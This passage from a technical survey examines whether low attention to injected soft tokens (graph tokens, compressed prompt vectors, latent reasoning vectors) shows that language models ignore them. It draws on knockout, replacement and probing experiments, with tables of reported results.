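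Gemma-4 shows that looking like a sink on an attention map is not enough reason to dismiss an image token. Its sinks resemble those of Qwen3-VL in their share of the attention and, more loosely, in the direction of their keys, but they have different value vectors.

### Three studies of graph tokens

Graph language models convert a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations, into soft tokens and answer questions about it. A typical task is to name the subject area of one paper. In the published designs of three such models, LLaGA, GraphGPT and TEA-GLM, researchers train a projection that produces these tokens and keep the language model frozen.

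**Attention compared with rewiring.** In *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured attention from the output to the graph tokens in the first, middle and last three layers of LLaGA and GraphGPT. The graph tokens received some attention at every depth, from which they infer that the models do not ignore these tokens.

In a stronger test from the same paper, the researchers rewired the connections around each node with an algorithm designed to cause errors. LLaGA's accuracy on Cora, a network of computer science papers, fell from 87.5% to 48.7%. On another network, Pubmed, GraphGPT's accuracy was almost unchanged, going from 80.7% to 80.5%, while LLaGA's fell from 92.1% to 60.3%. TEA-GLM also barely changed. Attention was present in both LLaGA and GraphGPT, so its presence did not reveal this difference.

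GraphGPT and TEA-GLM receive the text of the paper they have to classify as well as graph tokens, whereas LLaGA receives only graph tokens. Zhang, Yu and colleagues conclude that GraphGPT and TEA-GLM rely mainly on the text. But rewiring changes only the connections and leaves a paper's own features in place, so GraphGPT may still read those features from its graph tokens.

LLaGA gave more attention to the ordinary text of its instruction than to the graph tokens, but made little use of what the instruction said. When the instruction asked for the *least* likely subject area, LLaGA repeated its original answer for about 98% of the Cora papers it had classified correctly. When the researchers replaced the instruction with an irrelevant sentence, such as one about ducks planning a concert, LLaGA still named a subject area about 99% of the time.

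**Shuffled connections.** Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Mechanisms Perspective*, followed LLaGA's approach with Llama-2-7B. They describe the language model as fine-tuned, so it may not have been strictly frozen. They disrupted the graph to increasing degrees. The mildest disruption swapped groups of second-order neighbours (the neighbours' neighbours) between first-order neighbours, a heavier one mixed first- and second-order neighbours, and the heaviest brought in unrelated nodes.

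| Dataset | Intact | Groups swapped | Neighbours mixed | Unrelated nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiCS | 78.6% | 78.5% | 76.7% | 70.8% |
| Pubmed | 83.7% | 83.6% | 77.0% | 78.4% |
| Amazon-Ratings | 44.9% | 39.8% | 39.8% | 39.1% |
| Roman-Empire | 80.9% | 79.2% | 62.9% | 57.8% |

How much the model depends on the connections evidently varies with the data. The mildest disruption had almost no effect on WikiCS and Pubmed, but it lowered accuracy on Amazon-Ratings by 5 points, and mixing the neighbours lowered accuracy on Roman-Empire by 18 points. The statement in the paper's introduction that shuffling the connections had almost no effect therefore does not hold for every dataset.

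On Roman-Empire, training changed how attention was distributed over the graph tokens but left the average almost the same. The change in attention from neighbours to the central node agreed with the shuffling test. This attention rose on Roman-Empire, where the connections clearly mattered, and fell on datasets where Guan and colleagues judged that the model had failed to use them. Attention between particular tokens can therefore be more informative than the total on the group, though this agreement was found on only a few datasets.

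**Pruning the most activated tokens.** In *When Graph Tokens Sink*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for sinks in LLaGA and TEA-GLM by finding graph tokens with very large values in a few entries of the residual stream. They removed the two tokens with the largest such values from each input and compared the effect with that of removing two random non-sink graph tokens. The table gives node classification accuracy.

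| Model and dataset | All tokens | Two most activated removed | Two random others removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA, Arxiv | 77.0% | 77.0% | 74.4% |
| LLaGA, Cora | 88.4% | 88.0% | 80.5% |
| LLaGA, PubMed | 94.6% | 95.0% | 89.2% |
| TEA-GLM, Arxiv | 56.7% | 56.7% | 44.4% |
| TEA-GLM, Cora | 13.3% | 13.0% | 12.8% |
| TEA-GLM, PubMed | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.4% |

Removing the most activated tokens lowered scores by at most 0.4 points, whereas removing other tokens lowered them by up to 12. The contrast was weaker when the models had to predict whether two nodes were linked. On that task, TEA-GLM's score on Cora fell by 3.3 points without its most activated tokens and by 4.5 without random other tokens. On PubMed, removing the most activated tokens had a slightly larger effect than removing random others (a loss of 1.7 points against 0.9).

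Zhang, Zhou and colleagues chose the tokens by activation, so these experiments do not show that high attention is a poor guide. Of TEA-GLM's five graph tokens, the first two are usually the activated ones, but the last three often receive more attention. On Arxiv, removing the first two did little harm, while removing two of the others made the model perform much worse, so attention correctly indicated which tokens mattered more there.

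LLaGA comes closer to the classic sink pattern. Its two most activated tokens were always padding, which fills whichever of the 111 graph positions are left empty when a node has too few neighbours. Removing padding unsurprisingly does little harm. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' more informative finding is that these padding tokens received the most attention in inputs with few real neighbours, and less as the number of real neighbours grew.

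## What low attention on injected tokens implies

A researcher who finds that injected tokens receive 0.2% of the attention may conclude that the model does not read them. Written out in full, the argument rests on four premises:

1. In a decoder-only transformer, later positions can get information from an injected token only through attention.
2. The measurement covers every route by which that information could reach the output.
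3. A small attention weight makes only a small change at the position that attends.
4. Nothing later in the model, or in the text it generates, enlarges that change.

The first premise is true, except when the injected vector sits at the position that makes the prediction. The other three can each fail.

Injected tokens are unnecessary if every later position gives them exactly zero attention in every layer and head. In theory a softmax never gives an exact zero, so in practice this requires a knockout, which blocks the attention directly. When Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to an injected vector in all 32 layers of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B, the model's test accuracy returned to what it had been without the vector. In a normal run the weights are small but not zero, and the answer position alone has 1,024 of them for each injected token, one per head in each layer.

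### How a weakly attended token can still matter

Attention from the answer position to an injected vector misses information that reaches the answer position through another token. Suppose the vector comes before the text. In the second layer, the first word of the text puts 60% of its attention on the vector in every head, and no other position ever attends to the vector. In a later layer, the answer position puts half of its attention on that first word.

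The answer position's attention to the vector is then zero, and the average attention to the vector over all 100 positions and 32 layers is 0.019%. But the vector still reaches the answer position through the first word, with a combined weight of 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Generated text can also be the intermediate step, so declining attention during generation does not mean that the vectors have lost their influence.

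The third premise depends on the value vectors, as heads A and B showed earlier. It also matters which change the researcher has in mind. Let $w$ be the attention mass on the true vectors in one head, $\bar{v}$ their average value vector, and $\tilde{o}$ the head's output from the ordinary tokens alone. If a replacement has mass $w'$ and average value vector $\bar{v}'$, the two outputs differ by

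$$o-o'=w(\bar{v}-\tilde{o})-w'(\bar{v}'-\tilde{o})$$

The first term is the effect of having the true vectors instead of none. It is small when $w$ is small, provided the value vectors are not unusually long. But a small $w$ does not limit the second term. A replacement that attracts much more attention than the original can change the output even if the original had little effect on it, so researchers should also measure the attention on the replacement.

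The fourth premise fails most easily when two outputs are nearly tied. Suppose the scores for "yes" and "no" are 10.02 and 10.00. An injected token that gets 0.3% of the attention, with a value vector that would add 10 points to "no" at full attention, adds 0.03 and puts "no" ahead. The probability of "yes" falls by less than one percentage point, but a model that always picks the most probable token now gives the opposite answer and bases the rest of its output on it.

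In an experiment by Tarasov and colleagues, a disturbance as small as a rounding difference was enough to change the output. They trained each vector until the right token had the highest score at every position, even if only by a narrow margin. When frozen Llama-3.1-8B then generated the text one token at a time, only 68.5% of the tokens matched. The fast attention kernel adds up its terms in an order that depends on the sequence length, which changed the rounding enough to put a wrong token first, and one early error then disrupted the rest of the text.

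The error-free regeneration described earlier holds only when generation repeats the calculation from training. Requiring the right token to lead by at least 2 points raised the match to 97.1%, but each vector then held fewer tokens.

### Early and late layers in *Progressive Cramming*

The same paper has the most detailed evidence from strictly frozen models that the layers with the most attention to injected embeddings can differ from the layers that read them. Tarasov and colleagues put one trainable vector in front of a passage and trained it until the model predicted the first token correctly. They then added the rest of the passage to the target one token at a time, continuing each time from the vector they already had. They allowed at most 1,000 training steps for each new token and 10,000 for the whole passage, and stopped at the first token for which training failed.

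The trained vector received between 20% and 60% of the attention in some layers, and it lowered the model's accuracy considerably. On HellaSwag, the model reads a short description and picks the most likely of four endings. The researchers trained a separate vector for each description and placed it before the text, which stayed in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.91% to 40.80% (guessing would give 25%). On ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions, it fell from 63.54% to 43.31%. These scores include only the vectors that reproduced their text perfectly, about 98% of them, so poor compression does not explain the drop.

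The researchers then blocked attention to the vector in three ways, and measured HellaSwag accuracy and *reconstruction* each time. Reconstruction is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly given the vector and the true preceding text.

In the first test, they blocked one layer at a time. Blocking any of the earliest layers sharply reduced reconstruction, while HellaSwag accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. Blocking any one of the late layers, where the vector received the most attention, changed neither measure much.

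The second test blocked attention to the vector in the first layer, then in more and more of the layers after it. HellaSwag accuracy returned to normal once the first several layers were blocked, even though the late layers could still attend to the vector. Reconstruction got steadily worse as more layers were blocked.

The third test blocked layers in the opposite order, from the last towards the first. HellaSwag accuracy stayed near its reduced level through most of the network and recovered only when the blocking reached the early layers. This rules out the objection that blocking a single late layer made little difference only because the other late layers kept accuracy low. The second test suggests that the early layers are redundant in this way, since blocking one of them hardly helped HellaSwag accuracy but blocking several restored it completely.

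Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the high attention in late layers results from the vector's presence and does not cause the harm. The tests support this well, and the pattern was the same in two other frozen models, Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B. Early layers probably copy information from the vector into the text positions, and later layers work with the copies. Attention measured only in the late layers, whether high or low, would therefore be a poor test of whether the model reads the vector.

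The experiment is a weaker counterexample to the claim that *very* low attention means no reading, because the early layers' attention to the vector was lower than the late layers' but not necessarily negligible. No one has yet shown the same pattern for a vector that receives, say, 0.2% of the attention in every layer of a frozen model.

### Was it the content or the slot?

A knockout removes the slot's share of attention along with its content, so the knockouts alone do not show that the model uses the content. Tarasov and colleagues addressed this by replacing the trained vector with a random one. They ran this control on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with five worked examples in the prompt, but not on HellaSwag.

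| Frozen model | No vector | Vector trained on the examples | Vector trained on the whole prompt | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2% | 48.1% | 0% | 62.7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.1% | 56.1% | 0% | 59.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 28.2% | 21.3% | 4.8% | 27.0% |

With a vector trained on the whole prompt, the first three models produced no valid answers. The random vector lowered Llama's score by only half a point, so an unfamiliar vector in the slot does not by itself cause this failure.

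The comparison may not be entirely fair, because the paper does not make clear whether the prompt's ordinary text stayed in place in the two compressed conditions. If the trained vector replaced the question, the model had a much harder task than it did with a random vector, which must have left the question readable. The SmolLM2 result is also less clear than the Llama result. A random vector lowered SmolLM2's score by 4.3 points and a vector trained on the examples lowered it by 5.1, so most of the second drop could come from inserting any vector at all.

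Reconstruction is stronger evidence than attention that the model uses the injected vectors. Each vector makes the model reproduce a specific passage, often hundreds of tokens long, which a random vector could not do.

### Less attention and more information

Attention to the vector is also a poor measure of how much information the model extracts from it. The table compares the average attention on the vector with the length of text the vector could hold. These runs used ten passages per model, so the length for Llama-3.1-8B is below the 1,438 tokens from the main experiment.

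| Frozen model | Attention on the vector | Tokens reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 65.7% | 61 |
| Pythia-160M | 50.9% | 11 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 49.9% | 370 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% | 1,064 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.0% | 902 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.0% | 286 |

Gemma-3-4B gave its injected vector an eighth as much attention as SmolLM2-360M did, but recovered more than four times as much text. Gemma's attention was lower partly because larger models can recover longer passages, where each token competes with more others for attention. Gemma's 8% is still far above an even share for one token among a few hundred, and it looks low only compared with the 61% that the first token receives in Gemma when there is no injected vector.

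A comparison within one model avoids the difference in size. When Tarasov and colleagues left out the special token that normally marks the beginning of the text in Llama-3.1-8B, average attention to the injected vector fell from 38.1% to 18.9%, while the number of tokens the vector could hold rose from 1,064 to 1,412. The longer passages may account for some of the fall in attention, and attention varied a lot between passages. Even so, using attention to judge which of the two vectors the model read more would have given the wrong order.

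Another experiment fits the idea that a few early layers can do much of the reading. The researchers kept only the first four of SmolLM2-1.7B's 24 layers and briefly retrained them on ordinary text, so this was no longer the original frozen model. One vector could then hold 404 tokens, compared with 335 for the full model.

### Low attention and little use in visual reasoning

Low attention and lack of use sometimes occur together. The clearest cases come from *latent visual reasoning*, in which a vision-language model interrupts its written answer, generates a short block of vectors, and then continues writing. Developers want these vectors to work like mental images, so they train the model to make them match an encoded helper image, usually a crop of the relevant part of the original picture.

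*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) tested four such systems: LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn. Their language models were trained for this task, so none of the results below are about frozen models. For three of the systems, the paper measured attention from the final answer to the vectors, averaged over all layers and heads.

| System | Its own vectors | Vectors from the correct helper image | Zero vectors |
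|---|---|---|---|
| LanteRn | 0.24% | 0.34% | 1.43% |
| LVR | 1.84% | 2.03% | 2.84% |
| Monet | 1.14% | 0.82% | 1.58% |

In all three systems, the vectors that contained nothing received the most attention. LanteRn gave zeros six times as much attention as it gave its own vectors. The text immediately after the vectors attended to them more than the answer did (4.02% in LVR, for example), so some information could have reached the answer through that text.

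Replacement tests can check this because they cover all the routes together. The next table gives accuracy for the same versions of the systems on VisCoT, a set of image questions that comes with the correct helper images. All three systems had trained on data from this set.

| Vectors in the slots | LanteRn | LVR | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 78% | 73% | 83% |
| Correct helper image | 79% | 77% | 86% |
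| Image region from another example | 78% | 73% | 81% |
| Random noise | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Zeros | 79% | 76% | 85% |
| No vectors | 79% | 78% | 83% |

LanteRn did equally well with its own vectors, noise or nothing, as its very low attention to the vectors would suggest. On two other tests, V\* and a set of perception questions called BLINK, at least one uninformative replacement kept each system's accuracy within two points of normal.

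Viveiros and colleagues also checked whether any system did significantly better with its own vectors than with each of the four uninformative replacements. None did, across six model versions and three tests. This standard is demanding because a system can fail it if just one replacement scores well by chance. BLINK and V\* also had only 265 and 191 questions, so the VisCoT results, based on 3,000 questions, are more reliable.

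The rule is well justified, though, because some replacements disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to missing information. An earlier version of Monet, before its final stage of training, fell from 76% to 41% on VisCoT when its vectors were replaced with zeros, but scored 78% when they were removed. A researcher who tried only zeros would have wrongly concluded that the model depended heavily on the vectors' contents.

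The VisCoT results for LVR and Monet are slightly less negative than the researchers' summary suggests. LVR scored four points higher with vectors from the correct helper image than with vectors from another example, and Monet scored five points higher. With 3,000 questions, differences of that size are unlikely to be chance, so the content of the vectors did affect some answers even though the vectors received about 1% or 2% of the attention. The correct content was of little practical help, because vectors of zeros did almost as well. The difference seems to come mostly from the other example's vectors misleading the model and lowering its score.

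### The same slots after different training

Low attention to injected tokens might mean that a model cannot read vectors in those slots, or that it has no reason to. Viveiros and colleagues favour the second explanation. A crop of the picture contains nothing that the full picture lacks, so a model in training can ignore the crop's vectors and still answer correctly.

They tested this by retraining LanteRn on images with the relevant region covered. The helper images stayed intact, so the vectors were the only source of information about what was covered. For comparison, they retrained a second copy on the ordinary images.

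| Vectors in the slots | Trained and tested on ordinary images | Trained and tested with the region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Correct helper image | 79% | 75% |
| Image region from another example | 78% | 61% |
| Random noise | 79% | 59% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% |

The model in the right-hand column clearly used the vectors, because it scored 14 points higher with the correct helper image than with a helper image from another example. The same difference was one point for the model in the middle column.

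A second experiment used puzzles in which the model has to work out how one Tetris-like shape was rotated and apply the same rotation to another. The helper image showed the shape after rotation. The retrained model solved 86% of the puzzles with vectors from the correct helper image, 30% with vectors from another puzzle's helper image, and 25% with zeros, which is no better than guessing. It solved only 33% with the vectors it generated itself.

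The problem in that last case was the quality of the vectors, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 across different puzzles and so gave the model little information about which puzzle it was solving. Replacement tests need to account for this, because swapping two nearly identical vectors will change almost nothing, even in a model that reads them closely. The researchers avoided this problem by taking their replacements from actual images.

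The attention measurements cover only the released systems. Repeating them on the two retrained models would directly test the argument from low attention. If the model trained on covered images still gave its vectors well under 1% of its attention, a figure like LanteRn's 0.24% would be almost no evidence about whether a model reads its vectors.

### Two systems for arithmetic problems

Wei and colleagues measured attention in RoT and DLR-SFT, two systems trained to reason in vectors, and also ran replacement tests on both. RoT's vectors can take any value, while DLR-SFT's come from a fixed set of codes. The tests used 300 grade-school problems and left the question in the prompt.

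| | RoT | DLR-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the vectors | 33% | 5% |
| Accuracy with its own vectors | 43% | 53% |
| With vectors from another problem | 42% | about 53% |
| With one fixed set for every problem | 43% | about 53% |
| With random vectors of the same length | about 1% | 52% |
| With the slots removed | about 1% | 51% |

DLR-SFT attends little to its injected vectors and also depends little on them. No change the researchers made to the vectors lowered its score by more than two points, but hiding the question from the part of the process that produces the answer lowered it to 1%.

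In RoT, the model paid far more attention to the injected vectors and could not work without them, yet vectors from a different problem did just as well as the right ones. Wei and colleagues describe the vectors as interchangeable control signals. They may switch the model into the state in which it answers. Since RoT's vectors carry hardly any recoverable reasoning, we cannot tell from the swap whether the model would have used vectors that carried more.

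The researchers also found that 98% of RoT's individual answers and 93% of DLR-SFT's stayed the same when the system received another problem's vectors. DLR-SFT, which had the lower attention, therefore changed its answers more often, about 7% of the time compared with 2% for RoT. Both rates are low, but their order is the opposite of what one would expect from attention. By the definition of use adopted here, DLR-SFT uses the content of its vectors slightly.

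CALR, the third system in the comparison, uses trained adapters on a frozen base model. When its vectors were replaced with those from another problem, its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 1.4%, and only 1.3% of its answers stayed the same. It still scored 61.9% when it kept its own vectors but the question was hidden from the answering step. Training had often hidden the question at that step, so the model had to learn to answer from the vectors, as with the covered images in LanteRn.

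Attention ranks the three systems in a sensible order for overall dependence on the vectors. CALR gave the vectors 69% of the attention that went to either the question or the vectors, compared with 39% for RoT and 6% for DLR-SFT. Gradients give a less sensible order. Wei and colleagues divided the size of the gradient at the vectors by its size at the question, and got 1.12 for RoT, 0.26 for CALR and 0.13 for DLR-SFT. By that measure, RoT would look the most dependent on its vectors, even though it makes no difference to RoT which problem they came from.

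### Claims that rest on attention alone

In *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, Liu, Min and Cheng (2026) trained Llama models to insert a vector wherever their confidence in the next word is low. Each vector mixes the model's hidden state with an average of word embeddings weighted by the probability the model gives each word. The language model is not frozen during this training.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the model uses these vectors by running Llama-3.1-8B on 100 problems and measuring the attention the vectors received in the last layer, averaged over heads. For comparison, they trained a version with *pause tokens*, which give the model extra computation but contain no information about the problem. The vectors received substantially more attention than the pause tokens. The researchers took this as a sign that the model "actively leverages the information encoded in the generated latent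 tokens" and benefits from more than the extra computation.

The measurement cannot support that conclusion. It covers only the last layer, and the knockouts in *Progressive Cramming* suggest that late layers are a poor place to look for reading. The two versions were also trained differently, which can change attention for many reasons. RoT shows that a trained model can give vectors a third of its attention even when it makes no difference which problem they came from. Low attention on the pause tokens is also weak evidence that they contribute only computing time, since even a lift below 1, as in MUX, does not establish that a model ignores the tokens.

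The same paper has better evidence in its ablations. When the researchers made the trained model ignore the vectors while answering, average accuracy over four sets of arithmetic problems fell from 52.4% to 43.3% in the 3-billion-parameter model, and from 68.8% to 62.3% in the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model lost 17 points on one set and gained almost two on another.

These results show that the vectors help overall, which attention could not show. They don't show whether the help comes from what each vector contains, because RoT also got much worse without its vectors. Liu and colleagues could test this by giving the model vectors from a different problem, in the same positions and with the same lengths, and counting how many answers change. Their plots suggest that this would be a fair test, because the vectors for different problems remained clearly distinct even after six steps,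 so swapping them would meaningfully change the input.

The same test would work less well on Coconut, which feeds a model's hidden states back in as input. In a version of Coconut that Liu and colleagues trained from Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors for twenty different problems were almost identical after two steps. If a swap changed no answers, it could mean that the model doesn't use the vectors, or that the swapped vectors were nearly the same.

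Coconut's vectors seem to matter more for some tasks than others. Viveiros and colleagues summarise two studies of it. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that Coconut learns shortcuts more readily than a model trained on written reasoning, and that its vectors have limited influence on the answer. The second finding comes from a model trained on logic and tested on world-knowledge questions, so it may not hold elsewhere. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that they could shorten or remove the sequence of vectors without lowering accuracy on logic problems. The vectors seemed to matter more in mathematics.

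Attention measured on a logic test such as ProsQA is therefore little evidence of what the model does on GSM8K, and vice versa. A researcher who suspects from low attention that Coconut is taking a shortcut should first remove the vectors on each task separately. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model doesn't need the vectors for that task, but it may still be solving the problem properly from the question alone. To show that it takes a shortcut, the researcher needs new problems in which the suspected shortcut leads to the wrong answer. On ProsQA, for instance, the researcher could find a superficial feature that usually marks the correct option, attach it to an incorrect one, and see whether the model chooses that option.

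## Probing whether injected tokens hold readable content

If swapping one injected vector for another never changes the model's answers, the vectors may hold no relevant information, or the model may ignore what they hold. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to recover a property such as the colour of a car from the model's internal vectors, can help tell these cases apart. Probing the injected vector tests whether it contains the information, and probing later positions tests whether the information has reached them.

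### One design, step by step

Suppose a trained connector turns each photograph of a car into one injected vector of 4,096 numbers for a frozen language model. The question "What colour is the car?" always follows the vector.

1. Collect 2,800 photographs, 700 for each of four colours. Use 1,600 to train the probe, 400 to choose its settings and 800 to test it, keeping all photographs of the same car in one group.
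2. For each photograph, save the raw injected vector. Also save the residual stream, after several layers, at the injected position and at the last token of the question.
3. Train a separate linear probe on each set of saved vectors.
4. Shuffle the colour labels among the photographs and train every probe again.

The test scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Vectors given to the probe | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
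|---|---|---|
| Raw injected vector | 92% | 25% |
| Injected position, layer 16 | 91% | 26% |
| Last question token, layer 2 | 27% | 24% |
| Last question token, layer 16 | 71% | 25% |

Guessing gives 25%, and with 800 test photographs a score could differ from that by about 3 points through chance alone.

The first row describes the connector, because the language model has not yet processed the vector. The second row adds little to it. The residual stream carries the injected vector forward even if no layer uses it, so without the raw-vector probe a researcher could wrongly attribute the 91% to the language model's processing.

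The last row is evidence that information about the colour reached the last token. The question is always the same, so without the injected vector the model would compute the same vector at the last token for every photograph. Any difference between those vectors must have come from the injected vector through attention. If the questions vary, their text may reveal the answer, so the researcher should also train a probe on runs without the slots.

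The shuffled labels show how well the probe scores when the labels are unrelated to the tokens. A linear probe with 4,096 inputs can usually fit any labels on 1,600 photographs perfectly, so only the test score is informative. If most of the cars were white, the shuffled-label score would be well above 25%, because the probe could always guess white.

### How much of the score belongs to the probe

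A probe can also score well by recognizing individual items and memorizing their labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a control for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an older pretrained language model that they kept frozen. For the control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict it. They called the difference between the scores on the real and random tags *selectivity*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still uses this definition.

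| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the large probe learns random tags almost as well, so we can learn little about ELMo from its accuracy. Selectivity can also change which layer looks more informative. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

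In the car example, the equivalent control would give each car one random colour in all its photographs. A probe could then beat chance only if photographs of the same car were in both the training and test groups.

Later researchers disputed what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but always has the same tag in the control. It argues that the best strategy is therefore pure memorization and the task no longer resembles language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. The paper questions the assumption that the probe alone is responsible for such a score. A vector that identifies the word already contains what the probe needs to look up the random tag.

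A probe trained on a row of injected vectors could also score well by detecting each vector's position rather than its content. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning would restore the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so position alone could help a probe predict success. As a control, the paper shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B's states and 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B's, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

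### Reading vectors through the output layer

The *logit lens* requires no training. It takes a hidden state $h$ from any layer, treats it as if it had come from the last one, and lists the tokens with the highest probability:

$$p=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the model's next-token scores.

The logit lens can fail on injected vectors for several reasons. The output matrix fits vectors from the last layer, and an earlier layer may store the same information in other directions. A single token may be too short to describe an image region. The softmax ranks the vocabulary for any vector, so the lens produces a list of words even when the list is meaningless.

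Krojer and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference matters. Their method, LatentLens, compares an image token with the hidden states that the same language model computes for words in about three million image captions. GPT-5 then judged the token interpretable if at least one of the five closest words fit the image region. Across 15 vision-language models, nine of them with a strictly frozen language model, GPT-5 judged 68% of image tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with words from the embedding table, and 24% with the logit lens.

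The standard is lenient, because a word could count even if it described something elsewhere in the image, so the figures are most useful for comparing the methods. The gap between the methods still means that a failed logit lens is weak evidence that an injected vector has no readable content. In the frozen models, image tokens entering the first layer most resembled text vectors from the middle of the network, around layers 8 to 16, while the embedding table and the output matrix are at the two ends.

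### Information that the model does not use

A probe and the model are two different readers of the same vector. In the car example, the probe finds the colour at the last question token, but the model might base its answer on something else. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a direct test in *Amnesic Probing* (2021): remove the property from the vector and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The researcher finds the directions that a linear probe relies on and collects them in a matrix $B$ with perpendicular columns of length 1. Subtracting them gives

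$$h'=h-BB^{\top}h$$

The researcher repeats this until a new linear probe scores at chance, then lets the model continue from $h'$. If the model still names the right colour, it did not need the information the probe found. Removing the same number of random directions controls for general damage to the vector.

The distinction matters in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which studied models trained to reason in vectors rather than frozen models. A linear map from these vectors recovered the hidden states of the corresponding written reasoning steps well, improving cosine similarity by 0.61 over using the vectors directly. Chang and colleagues describe the vectors as faithful encodings of the reasoning and the early ones as critical to the answer. But removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, and transplanting them from another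 problem changed 2.5%, compared with 95% for transplanted written reasoning. Editing a vector towards the right answer changed more answers (21.5% to 24.1%), which shows that a vector in that position can influence the output, but not that the original vector did.

### When the injected vectors are nearly identical

Before training a probe, it is worth checking whether the injected vectors differ between inputs. *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues, October 2026) reports that they often barely differ in G-Retriever, which answers questions about a graph by giving a language model one soft token computed from the graph, followed by a written description of the graph. Training changes the graph encoder and the projector that produces the token, while the language model, Llama-2-7B, stays frozen.

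| | ExplaGraphs | SceneGraphs | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between encoder outputs | 0.678 | 0.630 | 0.593 |
| Cosine between injected tokens | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| Score with the true token | 85.6% | 81.4% | 70.3% |
| Change with the average token | −0.2 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Change with a token from another graph | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| Score after training a constant token | 85.6% | 81.4% | 71.3% |

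The encoder's outputs for different graphs are clearly distinct, but after projection their tokens point in almost the same direction. Suppose each token is a shared average plus a remainder $r$ times as long, with all the remainders at right angles to the average and to each other. The cosine between two tokens is then $1/(1+r^2)$, which is 0.9975 when $r = 0.05$, close to the measured values for ExplaGraphs. A model could give such a token half its attention in every layer and still receive very little information about the particular graph.

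Replacing the token with zeros, by contrast, lowered scores by 60 to 82 points. The model relied on the part that all the tokens share, since a constant token trained through the same kind of projector, without any graph, did just as well. The model got its information about the graph mostly from the written description, and removing the description lowered scores by 19 to 51 points.

Di Francesco and colleagues also measured how much results vary between identical runs. When they ran the same model twice on WebQSP, 63% of the generated texts changed and the score moved by about one point. They therefore treated an effect as real only if it exceeded two points. Experiments that count changed answers after a swap also need to measure how many answers change without one.

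The projector seems partly responsible for the collapse. Its sigmoid function maps inputs to values between 0 and 1 and can therefore add a large shared component to the tokens. Given encoder outputs with an average cosine of only 0.024, an untrained sigmoid projector produced tokens with a cosine of 0.987, compared with 0.091 for an untrained GELU projector. But GELU tokens also became similar (0.914) when the encoder and projector were trained together on the answers, which did little to reward keeping the graphs distinct. Three later graph-prompting methods, one of which used LoRA, also collapsed, with cosines of at least 0.998, including in versions with up to 100 tokens per graph.

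Di Francesco and colleagues then trained the encoder in a separate first stage to keep inputs distinct, and added a second soft token to account for the general prompting effect. To test what the tokens contained, they used half of the test examples to fit a linear map from the raw injected token to a sentence embedding of the graph written as text. For each remaining example, they ranked all candidate graphs by similarity to the predicted embedding. The closer the correct graph was to the top, the better the token identified it. They used a constant token as the control.

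| System with frozen Llama-2-7B | Token cosine | Median rank of correct graph (control) | Change with another graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Retriever, SceneGraphs | 0.993 | 248 (500) | −1.1 |
| Two-stage, SceneGraphs | 0.133 | 427 (500) | −5.3 |
| Two-stage without the question, SceneGraphs | 0.225 | 185 (500) | −0.3 |
| Two-stage, ExplaGraphs | 0.099 | 41 (139) | −1.4 |

On SceneGraphs, ranking the tokens by how decodable they were gives almost the reverse of ranking them by their effect on the answers. The token from which the graph was hardest to recover had the largest effect. The probe may have missed the information that affected the answers, because it compressed each description into one sentence vector and cut off 23% of the descriptions. The most decodable token came from a version whose encoder never received the question. This token did affect the answers once the researchers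 removed the written description, so the text had been masking its use.

The two-stage system produced distinct tokens but scored only 72.5% on SceneGraphs, so distinct tokens did not guarantee better answers. Near-identical tokens can also affect accuracy. When G-Retriever used Qwen2.5-3B on ExplaGraphs, its tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.998, yet substituting another graph lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

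### Decodable patterns in models that never learned to reason in vectors

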